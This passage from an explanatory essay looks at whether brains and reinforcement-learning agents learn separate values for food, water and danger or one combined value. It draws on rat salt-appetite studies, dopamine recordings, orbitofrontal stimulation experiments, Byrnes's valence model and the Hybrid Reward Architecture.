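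Later that day the rats tasted the salt water again and showed signs of liking it. After several days at normal sodium levels, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, even though the rats had enjoyed the salt water the last time it followed the lever. If the lever's appeal reflected a single value learned from experience, it should have stayed higher.

This example compares four kinds of learner. Suppose the lever signals 5 units of salt one step later, γ is 0.8, and the weight for salt changes from −1 to +1 when the rat is depleted of salt.

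| What the rat learns about the lever | Value when normal | Value at first sight when depleted |
|---|---|---|
| One overall value | −4 | −4 |
| A salt value from rewards already multiplied by need | −4 | −4 |
| The amount of salt to expect (4), multiplied by need at choice | −4 | 4 |
| One value for each combination of lever and bodily condition | −4 | None learned yet |

The second row corresponds to an earlier model in which each need has its own value, but the need multiplies the reward during learning. Millidge and colleagues note that it behaves like their model as long as needs are constant. When needs change, however, it adjusts only after receiving the reward again. Separate evaluators are therefore not enough to explain the rats' behavior, because the need must also be applied after learning.

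The critic can always reply by including hunger or thirst in the description of the state and fitting one score to the animal's choices. That score can still describe what the rats in the last row did, but it doesn't easily explain how they learned to do it, because they had never seen the lever while short of salt. They could have generalized from other conditions, but ordinary value learning gives them no reason to generalize from disgust to attraction.

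Models based on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state, have a similar limitation. They treat anything that brings the body closer to its ideal state as rewarding. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies this idea to how dopamine neurons respond to salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the activity of these neurons falls below normal when a rat tastes salt, but peaks if the rat is salt-deprived. A homeostatic model can explain this change in the response to the taste. But according to Millidge and colleagues, such models learn one overall value, so they can't explain why a rat approaches the lever before tasting anything.

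Reward Bases reproduces the salt experiment only when Millidge and colleagues assume that rats are born with a separate evaluator for salt and scale the model's values to match the amount of approach behavior in the data. The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce the result, but not that rats use it.

Other experiments suggest that the instant change has limits. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats failed to perform actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. If rats always weighted separate action values by current need, those actions should also have become attractive at once. Robinson and Berridge think the crucial difference is whether there is a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive. In an older study, rats did press more on a lever closely associated with salt, but that lever was both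 a cue and something to act on.

### Nineteen neurons

If the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward, some dopamine neurons should respond more to errors about one type than to errors about another. Millidge and colleagues found only one published experiment that could test this in individual neurons. In that experiment, Lak and colleagues showed a monkey five pictures, three of which predicted different amounts of juice and two different amounts of banana, and estimated from its choices how much it valued each reward. The analysis covers 19 dopamine neurons, all from that monkey.

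Two of the 19 neurons fired well below their normal rates after the picture for the large piece of banana. Under the classic account, every neuron should have fired more after both this picture and the one for the largest juice reward, because the monkey liked these rewards best. Across the 19 neurons, responses to the two pictures were almost uncorrelated.

Millidge and colleagues then predicted each neuron's number of spikes from

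b₀ + b₁R + b₂IR,

where R is the monkey's valuation of the reward and I is 1 for juice and −1 for banana. The neuron's sensitivity to value is then b₁ + b₂ for juice and b₁ − b₂ for banana, and the classic account implies that b₂ is zero. All 19 neurons responded to value, and for 7 of them b₂ differed significantly from zero. The researchers didn't correct the individual tests for the number of neurons, but about one false positive would be expected at their 5% threshold. When they shuffled the reward types 1,000 times, they never got as many as seven.

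Most neurons responded to both juice and banana, in different proportions. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the model, where each neuron signals the error for a single type of reward. But mixed signals can still train separate evaluators if neurons combine the errors in different proportions. The hungry animal that saw a fox and extra berries had errors of +2 for food and −2 for danger. If every neuron broadcast the sum, the signal would be zero and neither evaluator would learn. But if one neuron signals twice the food error plus the danger error, and another signals the food error plus twice the danger error, their signals are +2 and −2. A circuit that receives both can recover the original errors.

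Millidge and colleagues simulated a network with random mixtures of this kind. After training, its output for each picture was close to the monkey's valuation when the corresponding need was on, and close to zero when it was off. The mixed neurons are therefore compatible with Reward Bases, but this also means that neither pure nor mixed responses would be evidence against the general idea.

They also cite a more direct experiment, in which researchers delivered food or water straight into the stomach. Separate groups of dopamine neurons increased their firing, and a neuron's response to food didn't predict its response to water. Together with the monkey data, this makes it likely that some dopamine neurons distinguish between reward types, but it doesn't yet show that the striatum stores a separate value for each type.

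### When need is low, animals learn less

In the simplest version of Reward Bases, an animal learns as much about food when it is full as when it is hungry, and hunger affects only its choices. Millidge and colleagues report two findings that contradict this. Fish were more likely to choose a stimulus over an equally palatable alternative if they had first encountered it while hungry rather than full. In another study, animals were trained with a cue that predicted food. The dopamine neurons of animals trained while hungry later responded to the cue, whereas those of animals trained while full responded only to the food, as though the animals had learned nothing.

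To accommodate these findings, Millidge and colleagues multiply each error by the current need, so that the dopamine signal becomes mᵢδᵢ. In their derivation the need enters the learning rule a second time, and the value changes by

ΔVᵢ = αmᵢ²δᵢ.

An animal with a hunger of 0.5 learns about food a quarter as fast as one with a hunger of 1, and an animal with no hunger doesn't learn about it at all. With enough training, the two hungry animals would reach the same prediction.

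The modified model can still explain the salt experiment, even though the rats had no need for salt during training. Their weight for salt was negative, not zero, and its square is positive, so they would still learn how much salt to expect. The model does predict that an animal whose need is exactly satisfied will learn nothing about the corresponding reward, and so will show no instant change later.

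The need-weighted errors also fit measurements of dopamine in rats that had eaten their fill of one reward but not another. On the first trial afterwards, the lever for the unwanted reward produced a smaller dopamine response, before the rats had earned any of that reward by pressing. Millidge and colleagues fitted the needs to these data, so the match is not an independent test of the weights. The technique also measures total dopamine, which in the model is the sum of all the weighted errors, so it can't show whether the brain computed several errors before adding them.

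### Many errors about one reward

Neurons can also report different errors when there is only one reward. In the feature-specific model, each dopamine neuron computes its error from only part of the animal's situation, such as its position or what it has just seen. The total value is the sum of these features' contributions. If there are N groups of neurons, or channels, the error in channel i is

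δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x).

In the feature-specific model, every channel receives a share, r/N, of the same reward, and Vᵢ is one feature's contribution to predicting that reward. The channels' errors add up to the classic δ. The error in Reward Bases has the same form, but with a separate reward rᵢ in place of r/N.

Suppose a mouse runs down a maze, sees towers on both sides, and gets a reward if it turns towards the side with more towers. One channel tracks the towers and the other tracks the mouse's position. For simplicity, γ is 1. The channels start with values of 2 and 1. Another tower on the side with more towers raises the first value to 3, so the two values add up to a predicted reward of 4.

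| Event | Tower channel's error | Position channel's error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tower on the fuller side | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Reward of 4, as predicted | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| No reward | −3 | −1 | −4 |

The channels respond differently while the mouse is running, but the reward raises the error in both by 2 compared with no reward. Recordings from mice in such a maze show a similar pattern, with varied responses to towers and position on the way and much more uniform responses to the reward.

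*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports visual responses in dopamine neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum, and describes them as consistent with the feature-specific model. It also mentions the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, as another possible source of these responses.

A mouse that learned this way couldn't change its priorities by reweighting the channels, because the tower channel predicts how much the towers add to the total reward, not how much food or water is coming. A brain can therefore have many error signals without having many objectives.

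The responses of the 19 neurons could also be explained by a single value. One of the features contributing to it could be "this picture means juice", and a neuron that mainly received this feature would respond more to juice pictures. Millidge and colleagues found that the type and value of the reward explained the firing better than the identity of each picture, which makes a preference for particular images unlikely but doesn't rule out a more abstract feature like this one. Unexpected rewards would be a better test. In the feature-specific model, every channel receives the same reward signal, while in Reward Bases an unexpected piece of banana produces an error for food but not for juice.

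Some dopamine signals don't concern reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site. The researchers interpret this as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it expected to take it. For example, if a mouse's tendency to go left after a low tone grows from 0.5 to 0.9, the error when it goes left falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

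As this interpretation predicts, the signal shrank as the mice learned and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual tone. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on the signal. When the researchers stimulated dopamine release in this region, the mice became more likely to repeat the same action after the same sound. In their computational model, action errors alone can't teach an animal to pursue rewards, but they can stabilize habits that reward errors have established. This second teaching signal didn't give the mice a second kind of reward to pursue.

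Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in two parts of the striatum followed prediction errors about neutral events as well as rewards. Their rats first learned that one harmless cue predicted another, and only later learned about a reward.

### Flies and diffuse signals

The fruit fly's mushroom body, where flies learn to associate smells with good or bad outcomes, resembles the simplest version of Reward Bases. Its output neurons lie in separate compartments, each with its own dopamine neurons. Different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant events. Millidge and colleagues consider this an almost exact match for a circuit with one error per reward type.

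However, fly dopamine neurons also respond to novelty and movement. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* (Jiang and Litwin-Kumar, 2021) shows that such variety can arise without separate goals. The researchers trained a network with the general layout of the mushroom body, including 20 dopamine neurons, to learn which smells predicted reward or punishment. In the first set of tasks, its output was one number for how attractive a smell was. The researchers didn't specify what any dopamine neuron should report. The neurons developed varied responses, and a reward prediction error appeared only as a pattern across the whole population. A biologist who recorded a few of these neurons could easily conclude that the network had several objectives.

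Mammals lack such neat compartments. A single dopamine neuron can send branches over as much as 5% of the striatum, and the dopamine then spreads through the surrounding fluid. This would seem to blur separate errors into one. Wärnberg and Kumar simulated this arrangement in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* (2023). Their network learned to produce a movement in four dimensions. Each of four dopamine neurons signaled the error in one dimension by releasing dopamine from ten randomly placed points in the model striatum.

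Each striatal neuron received its own random mixture of the four errors. The network still learned, because the connections leading out of the striatum gradually adjusted to these mixtures, an effect called feedback alignment. After 5,000 trials, it performed better than a network whose striatal neurons all received the same signal. The same-signal network did no better than one whose striatum didn't learn at all.

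The advantage depended on how far the dopamine spread. If it spread too far, every neuron received the same sum, and if it hardly spread, most received nothing. Slow dopamine signals were also a problem unless other processes in the synapses compensated. The simulation shows that diffuse projections can still carry several errors if the neurons receive different mixtures. But Wärnberg and Kumar assumed that the dopamine neurons already had the four errors, and these errors concerned movement, not food or water.

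### Other ways to change a value at once

The rats could have approached the salt lever without having a separate value for salt. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) proposes that the brain recalculates how much an animal wants something whenever the animal meets a cue. Robinson and Berridge describe this as adding log κ to the learned reward value, where κ reflects the brain's current state. When κ is 1, the value stays the same. If log κ is 8, a learned value of −4 becomes +4. But adding 8 to the sugar lever's value as well would have made that lever much more attractive, which didn't happen, so the adjustment must depend on what each cue predicts. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered the salty taste itself, not just how unpleasant it had been.

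This is a form of model-based planning, in which an animal learns what follows what and uses that to evaluate its options. A planning rat learns that the lever leads to a salty taste, then evaluates that taste according to the rat's current condition. In Reward Bases, the rat learns only how much salt to expect after the lever, without representing the events in between.

Successor representations store something between the two. For each situation x, the animal learns M(x, x′), the expected number of future visits to every other situation x′, with later visits discounted. The value is then

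V(x) = Σ M(x, x′)r(x′),

added up over all x′. If salt becomes rewarding, the animal changes r for the situation in which it tastes salt, and the lever's value changes at once. (Engineers use a related method, called successor features, in machines.) In the room with 36 squares, this requires 36 × 36 = 1,296 stored numbers, compared with 36 × 3 = 108 for Reward Bases. In return, it can deal with any new set of rewards, while Reward Bases can deal only with new weights on kinds of reward that it has already tracked.

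All these explanations of the salt experiment require the body to treat salt as good when sodium is low, without having learned to. They differ in what the rat learned about the lever. Millidge and colleagues don't deny that mammals also plan, but they favor a simpler mechanism, partly because planning and successor representations take more computation and probably depend on the cortex, while flies adjust their behavior to their needs without a cortex. These reasons make a simpler mechanism plausible in rats, but they don't show which mechanism produced the response to the lever.

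The experiment by Costa and colleagues suggests that rats use more than separate reward values. At first, one neutral cue predicted another without any reward, so Reward Bases would have learned a value of zero for the first cue. Later, the second cue came to predict a reward. In the final test, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflected a value that the rats had inferred with support from the orbitofrontal cortex. A rat can make that inference by remembering which cue led to which, but Reward Bases can't produce it unless the rat experiences the first cue again in sequence with the second.

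## Do brains compute one overall value before they act?

An animal that learns about food, water and danger separately may still add up its predictions before it moves. Many neuroscientists think brains routinely do something like this, giving each option one number, its subjective value, and comparing the numbers to make a choice. They call the scale a common currency because it puts food, drink, money and effort in the same unit. Other researchers think the brain can select an action without any such number. A score can describe an animal's choices whether or not the animal computes one, so both sides need evidence from the brain itself.

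### Neurons that follow the value of juice

Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The choices showed how much each monkey valued one juice relative to the other. If a monkey picks one drop of juice A as often as three drops of juice B, then a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey. Researchers can then express every offer in drops of B and look for neurons whose firing follows these values. According to Washington University in St. Louis, Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory has found three groups of neurons in this region. One encodes the value of an individual offer, another the value of the chosen juice, and the third which juice the monkey chose. The region therefore has both the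 information a decision would need and its result.

Studies of people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Levy and Glimcher (2011) had hungry and thirsty people make risky choices for money, food and water. They found that signals for the different rewards converge on one scale in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, next to the orbitofrontal cortex. *The valuation system* (2013) combined 206 fMRI studies of subjective value. In some regions, the signal rose with value in some studies and fell in others, which may mean that it reflects arousal. In other regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the signal mostly rose with value. But fMRI averages over many neurons, so a region that responds equally to the value of food and of money may still contain separate neurons for each.

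A signal can also correlate with value without determining the choice. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with it. A better offer, for example, attracts more attention and makes an animal move more vigorously. Even neurons that only identify the options can appear to encode value. Suppose a monkey sees only three offers, and how strongly each neuron responds to an offer is unrelated to the offer's value. By chance, some neurons will fire most for the best offer and least for the worst, and others will do the reverse. Hayden and Niv note that the orbitofrontal cortex contains neurons of both kinds, but that most of its neurons show no relationship to value.

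A neuron's response to an offer may also depend on the alternative. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to option B when the monkey could have the better option A instead, and strongly to B when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv interpret this as a signal of relative preference, which would come after the comparison and so couldn't be an input to it. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, instead reported that the response to an offer stays the same when the alternative changes. An animal would need this kind of stable response if it ranked its options on one scale. The two results may be compatible, because neurons could ignore the alternative on any single trial but gradually adjust to the range of recent offers.

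### What happens when researchers change the signal

To find out whether these neurons affect choices, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys with an electric current (*Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, 2020). In the first experiment, the monkeys saw two offers of juice one after the other. A strong current of at least 100 microamps during the first offer made them favor the second, and the same current during the second offer made them favor the first, as if it had disrupted the valuation of whichever offer was on the screen. Stimulation during the second offer also made their choices less consistent. The monkeys could compare the juices only once the second offer appeared, so the current may have disrupted the comparison too.

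The second experiment used a weaker current of 50 microamps to raise values instead of disrupting them. The current excites the neurons for both juices because they are intermingled. But the neurons also adapt to the range of values on offer, and the researchers used this to predict which juice would gain more value. Suppose offers of juice A are worth 0 to 4, offers of juice B are worth 0 to 8, and each group of neurons covers its range with 0 to 20 spikes per second. One extra spike per second then represents 0.2 units of value for A and 0.4 for B. If the current adds two spikes per second to each group, A gains 0.4 and B gains 0.8, so the monkey should choose B more often.

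Across 97 sessions in two monkeys, the current did tend to favor the juice with the wider range. The monkeys also responded faster, as they normally did when the juice they chose was worth more. A theory without values would have to explain why the same current favors different juices in different sessions, depending on the range of offers. The result also shows that firing rates aren't a common currency. In the example, 20 spikes per second stands for 4 units of A but 8 units of B. If the brain compared raw firing rates, the extra spikes would cancel out, so the circuit that compares the juices must adjust for their ranges.

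A strong current can spread to nearby nerve fibers, so the effect on consistency might have come from another brain region. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa therefore repeated the test with only 5 to 15 microamps in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022). In 42 sessions with stimulation during the second offer, choices again became less consistent but didn't shift towards either juice or either position in the sequence. In 49 sessions with stimulation during the first offer, consistency didn't change. If the current had merely made the values noisier, stimulation during the first offer should also have reduced consistency, because the monkey would have had to remember a noisy value. Error rates and response times stayed the same, so the monkeys hadn't lost interest in the task. This is good evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex takes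 part in comparing the juices.

Results from rodents are less consistent. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of this region in rats while they chose between different goods, and their choices didn't change. The group had earlier switched off the outer part, also without effect. Switching off the inner part did disrupt the same rats' behavior in another task that depends on it, so the method worked. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that switching off the region did affect choices in mice, whose relative values for juices changed erratically. Ballesta and colleagues (2022) report that mice without the use of this region fell back on routines such as repeating their last choice or always licking on the same side. An animal can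 therefore keep choosing when the circuit that normally compares values is unavailable.

*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that value signals also exist in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, and that manipulating any of these regions influences decisions. Yet in an article from WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa says that the orbitofrontal circuit is responsible for every choice based on subjective preferences, probably including whom to marry. His stimulation experiments are weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the monkeys chose only between drinks, including peppermint tea and slightly salted water, and never had to weigh a drink against food or danger.

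### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv accept that brains can compute values when they need to, but deny that brains do so by default. They define value strictly, as a number that gives the worth of a single item, regardless of the alternatives, on a scale that covers all kinds of goods. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need such numbers, because they can take the orange if they are very thirsty and the car if they have to travel.

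They argue that simple heuristics can handle harder choices too. A person looking for an apartment can follow a lexicographic rule that starts with the rent, or take the apartment that wins on the most attributes, as the voting animal did with its sites. Laboratory studies in which people choose what information to uncover suggest that people do use such rules, because they tend to look at one attribute for all the options before moving on to the next, instead of fully evaluating each option.

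Honeybees choose a nest site in a similarly indirect way, without any bee working out a site's overall value. Sites can differ in about 20 respects, but each scout checks only three or four, and judges even those poorly, before signalling its estimate to the swarm. Sites that attract more bees gain further support, until the swarm settles on one. The number of bees supporting a site correlates with its quality.

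Hayden and Niv's main alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. The actor in an actor-critic system learns how strongly to favor each action, not how much reward the action brings. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of (0, 0, 1, 0), which are enough to act perfectly. But you couldn't tell from these strengths that two drops are better than one, or that the fourth action is as good as the third.

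Hayden and Niv support this with an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, in which people learned to choose between two options that sometimes brought rewards and between two that sometimes brought punishments. When the researchers later offered the worse of the rewarding options against the better of the punishing ones, people tended to choose the punishing one. An actor would do this because it had learned to favor that option over the other punishing one. Hayden and Niv say value learning can't explain this choice.

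That is true of value in their strict sense, but a learner with relative values would make the same mistake. Suppose the options in the rewarding pair yield 0.75 and 0.25 on average, and those in the punishing pair yield −0.25 and −0.75. The pairs' averages are then 0.5 and −0.5. Relative to these averages, the worse rewarding option has a value of −0.25 and the better punishing option has a value of +0.25, so the learner prefers the punishing option. The experiment is therefore evidence against a single scale that covers all situations, but not against numerical values in general.

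Learning a policy directly still requires a common currency during learning. The actor learns from a single prediction error, so something has to combine food, water and pain before the error reaches it. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning assumes a common currency in this sense. An actor alone also can't explain why rats short of sodium approached a salt lever the first time they saw it in that state, because their earlier experience would have trained the actor to avoid it.

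### A contest between actions

Other theories put the decision in the circuits that prepare movements. In Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis, the brain begins to prepare several available actions at once. The groups of neurons for these actions inhibit one another, while information about needs and likely outcomes strengthens some and weakens others, until one action wins.

Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia, a set of structures that includes the striatum, choose between competing actions. The output neurons of the basal ganglia normally inhibit the circuits that produce movement. The basal ganglia receive a signal for each candidate action, and the researchers call the strength of that signal its salience. The strongest signal releases its action from inhibition, while the other actions remain blocked. The animal therefore makes one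 movement without any central part of the brain having to list all the options and their values.

A small model shows how activity in such a contest relates to value. The hungry animal has one group of neurons for the bush and another for the stream. Their inputs are the weighted totals of 4.5 and 1.5, and each group inhibits the other by twice its own activity. Both groups' activity starts at zero. At every step, each group's activity moves halfway towards its input minus the inhibition it receives, or halfway towards zero if that difference is negative.

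| Step | Bush | Stream | Bush, if the stream is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 0.38 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 0.19 | 3.94 |
| End | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

At any moment, the activity for the bush is one number, but that number isn't the bush's value. At the second step, it is 2.63 with the stream available and 3.38 without it, although the bush is equally good in both cases. A researcher recording these neurons would find that their firing correlates with the bush's value and also depends on whether the stream is available.

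Several recordings fit this pattern. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options in sequence and found that many neurons encoded the difference in value between them once the second appeared. *Mechanisms underlying cortical activity during value-guided choice* (2012) describes a more realistic network that turns inputs about value into a choice. The network's signals changed over time in a way that closely matched magnetic recordings from the parietal and prefrontal cortex of people making decisions.

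The contest also doesn't have to follow a fixed ranking. Suppose the stream's input rises to 4 and the animal is already heading there, so the stream's activity starts at 3. The stream then inhibits the bush by 6, which is more than the bush's input of 4.5, so the bush never becomes active and the stream wins, even though the bush has the higher total. If both had started at zero, the bush would have won.

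However, the model contains a total for each action. The neurons for the bush receive excitation from the food and water evaluators and inhibition from the danger evaluator, which they add up to get 4.5. Salience in the model of Redgrave and colleagues is also a single number for each action. A contest between actions can therefore work without a central value signal and still depend on a scalar for each action. To avoid totals, the brain would have to hold separate contests for food, water and danger, then count each winner as a vote or apply some other rule.

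### Where the attributes come together

In an experiment published in 2017, Shinsuke Suzuki, Logan Cross and John O'Doherty looked for brain activity that reflected a food's overall value and the nutrients that contribute to it. They asked people how much they would pay for various foods, and how much fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins they thought each food contained. These beliefs predicted how much people would pay. In the fMRI data, both the inner and outer parts of the orbitofrontal cortex held information about a food's overall value, but only the outer part held information about its nutrients. An analysis of how the two parts interacted suggested that the inner part combines the nutrient information into an overall value. Because the experiment was correlational, it can't show that people needed this overall value to choose.

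Effort is a harder problem because it depends on the action rather than the food or drink. The brain could value the juice first and subtract the effort later, in the circuits that plan movements, or it could include the effort in each juice's value before planning a movement. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, argue for the second possibility. If they are right, the competition between movement plans may only carry out a decision the brain has already made.

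Bodily needs seem to affect the values of a reward's separate attributes as well as its overall value. *Reward-specific satiety and motivation* (2025) describes neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex that respond less to the taste of a food after the monkey has eaten its fill of that food. Other neurons there respond less to the food's sight and smell, or to the feel of cream in the mouth. The decrease is specific to the reward, so it can't come from a general loss of interest. Researchers first found this effect in the lateral hypothalamus, part of a brain structure that monitors and regulates the body's condition.

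### One valence or many winners

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Steven Byrnes proposed giving machines multi-dimensional rewards. He also described the basal ganglia as computing a value for every thought and then strengthening the higher-value thoughts in the cortex, though he called these details speculative. Within a few months, he had concluded that the brain does more or less what he had proposed for machines. The hypothalamus is central to the account he has developed since.

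In Byrnes's later version, a decision has three stages. First, the cortex produces a thought, such as a plan to go to the bush. Learned predictors in the cortex, striatum and related areas then forecast many innate signals, such as eating, pain or the bodily responses that go with fear. Finally, circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolution has largely fixed, combine these forecasts with the body's current condition into a single number that he calls valence. A thought with positive valence persists and may lead to action, while one with negative valence gives way to another thought.

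For the hungry animal, the forecasts for the bush are (6, 1, −2) and the valence is 4.5. If the animal becomes sick and food gets a weight of −1, the forecasts stay the same but the valence falls to −7.5, and the animal drops the plan. This scheme scalarizes at choice and, like Reward Bases, lets a change in need take effect immediately. The neurons that respond less to a food after a full meal don't fit the simplest version, in which the cortex makes the forecasts and need affects only a later step. Byrnes could answer that the hypothalamus sends information about need back to the cortex.

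Byrnes's view is partly compatible with Hayden and Niv's. Hayden and Niv mention Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's theory that people construct preferences when they have to choose, instead of looking up values they already hold. Similarly, valence in Byrnes's account arises only when someone has a particular thought, and it may change with how they think about the option. A person could therefore have no stored value for an apple, yet compute a total every time they consider eating one. Hayden and Niv disagree that people always compute this total, because they think people often choose without one.

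In the discussion under the essay by Smith and colleagues, Ben Smith called Byrnes's model of hunger reasonable but doubted that all decisions share the same final step. Reflexes clearly support his doubt, since a circuit in the spinal cord pulls a hand back from a hot pan. Habits may support it too.

Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, proposes a model between the two positions. A valuation system sets one number, the amount of reward the animal should aim for given its reserves, which is zero for food if the animal isn't hungry. A goal-directed system searches for an action that would bring this amount, while a habit system favors the animal's usual action in that situation, regardless of the reward currently available. The more certain system has more influence. Suppose a rat needs to press a lever with an intensity of 2 to get the reward it wants, but habitually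 presses with an intensity of 1. If both systems are equally certain, it presses at 1.5. The model has one overall value, but that value only partly determines the action. Bogacz assumes that the valuation system can compute this value and leaves open how the brain combines different needs.

### Experiments that could separate these views

Hayden and Niv propose a direct test of the common currency. Researchers would teach a monkey that each of two pictures promises 0.1 ml of juice and that a third promises 0.2 ml. They would then show the first two together for the first time. The neurons' response should resemble their response to the third picture if they encode value, but need not if they encode the identity of the pictures. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no such experiment. A combination of food and water would be a stronger test, because two amounts of juice share a unit even without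 a common currency. The researchers would first have to find a single reward that the monkey likes as much as the food and water together, since the two may be worth more or less in combination than separately.

Hayden and Niv's second proposal is to change what an animal prefers without changing what the options are worth, for example by exposing it to one option more often. A neuron that encodes value should then respond as before, while one that encodes preference should respond differently. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change when researchers shift people's preferences with such methods. But a defender of the common currency can say that the exposure changed subjective value too. If subjective value means whatever choices reveal, no experiment can separate it from preference. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this problem, so they also ask for a better definition.

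To decide between Byrnes's and Smith's accounts, researchers could compare trade-offs across different kinds of action. Suppose an animal accepts one unit of danger per unit of food, whether it is reaching for something nearby or setting out on a long trip. If hunger doubles the weight of food in a single combining mechanism, the animal should accept two units of danger per unit of food in both situations. If only one rate changes, the two decisions probably don't share a mechanism. If both change, hunger may still have acted on two separate mechanisms, so researchers would also have to disturb the suspected circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Byrnes's account predicts that this would change both trade-offs, while on Smith's it should be possible to change one without the other.

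## Do separate predictors improve credit assignment?

Keeping predictions separate might help brains learn, whether or not they add the predictions up before acting. It could improve credit assignment, which means working out what led to which reward. An animal that comes home well fed but bitten needs to connect the food with the berries and the bite with the fox, but a single score for the whole trip combines the two.

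### Where a gain could come from

Advocates expect each evaluator to learn faster because it predicts something simpler, may need fewer inputs and can ignore noise in the other rewards. But splitting the prediction isn't enough by itself. Take the animal that predicted (4, 2, −1) for food, water and danger and then had errors of (0, −1, −0.6). With weights of (1, 0.5, 1), these errors add up to −1.1. An animal that learned only the total would have predicted 4, received 0.5 and then predicted 3, so its error would be 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 − 4, which is also −1.1. In general, the changes in the separate values add up to the change in a single value:

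Σᵢ wᵢΔVᵢ(s) = α[Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ + γΣᵢ wᵢVᵢ(s′) − Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(s)] = ΔV_w(s).

If both animals keep a table of values, start from the same totals, use the same learning rate and follow the same policy, their totals stay equal after every step. The same is true if they use linear networks whose evaluators all receive the same inputs. In these cases, the animal with separate predictions learns no faster than the other.

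The totals can differ if the evaluators have different inputs. When the hungry animal saw a fox and extra berries, its errors were +2 for food and −2 for danger. An animal that learned only the total would have an error of zero and learn nothing. But if the food evaluator receives information only about berries and the danger evaluator only about foxes, the first learns to predict more food when there are more berries, and the second learns to predict more danger when there is a fox. The next time a fox appears without extra berries, the animal's total will be lower.

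Separate evaluators can also help by using different learning rates. Suppose the bush always provides 6 units of food, but on one trip in ten the animal loses 20 points to a fox. An animal that learns only the total needs a low learning rate, such as 0.01, to average out these rare losses. After ten trips, it has closed about 10% of the gap between its first prediction and the correct one. A separate food evaluator can use a rate of 0.5 and close 99.9% of its gap in the same ten trips, while the danger evaluator keeps the low rate.

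All of this happens before the animal chooses, so adding up the predictions doesn't undo it. If the separate predictions are more accurate after 100 trips, their total usually will be too. An animal that learns only the total may catch up later, in which case learning separate predictions was only faster.

Most current agents use nonlinear neural networks, for which the equality above doesn't hold. Experiments are needed to tell whether training such a network on separate errors works better.

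### Fruit and Ms. Pac-Man

The best-known experiments are in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017). Their agent, HRA, splits the reward into components and learns action values for each one in a separate output of the network, called a head. It then adds up the heads' values to choose an action.

In the first test, an agent moved around a grid of 100 squares and had to eat five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations. The task has up to 63,800 combinations of agent position and remaining fruit. A head that makes predictions about only one location has 200 combinations to cover, because fruit at the other nine locations doesn't affect its predictions.

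The researchers compared HRA with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns one value for each action, and HRA did clearly better. Both agents had the same network, with a hidden layer of 250 units, ten heads and a final layer that added the heads together. The DQN learned from the error in the total, while HRA learned from a separate error for each head. Both trained on random movements, so neither could benefit from better exploration, and the researchers tuned the learning rate and discount factor for each.

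HRA's advantage over DQN seems to come from correcting each head separately. Separate Q-learners can overestimate what the agent will get, so the two agents might instead have differed because they were learning different totals. But HRA did best when each head predicted the reward from moving at random, and those ten predictions add up to exactly what a DQN would learn for random movement. The researchers also trained a DQN on that total, and it did worse than the ordinary DQN, which did worse than HRA.

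HRA improved further when each head received only the agent's position and its own fruit. The DQN got worse with the same restricted network, probably because the best route depends on where all the fruit is, and a sum of predictions about single fruits can't represent that dependence.

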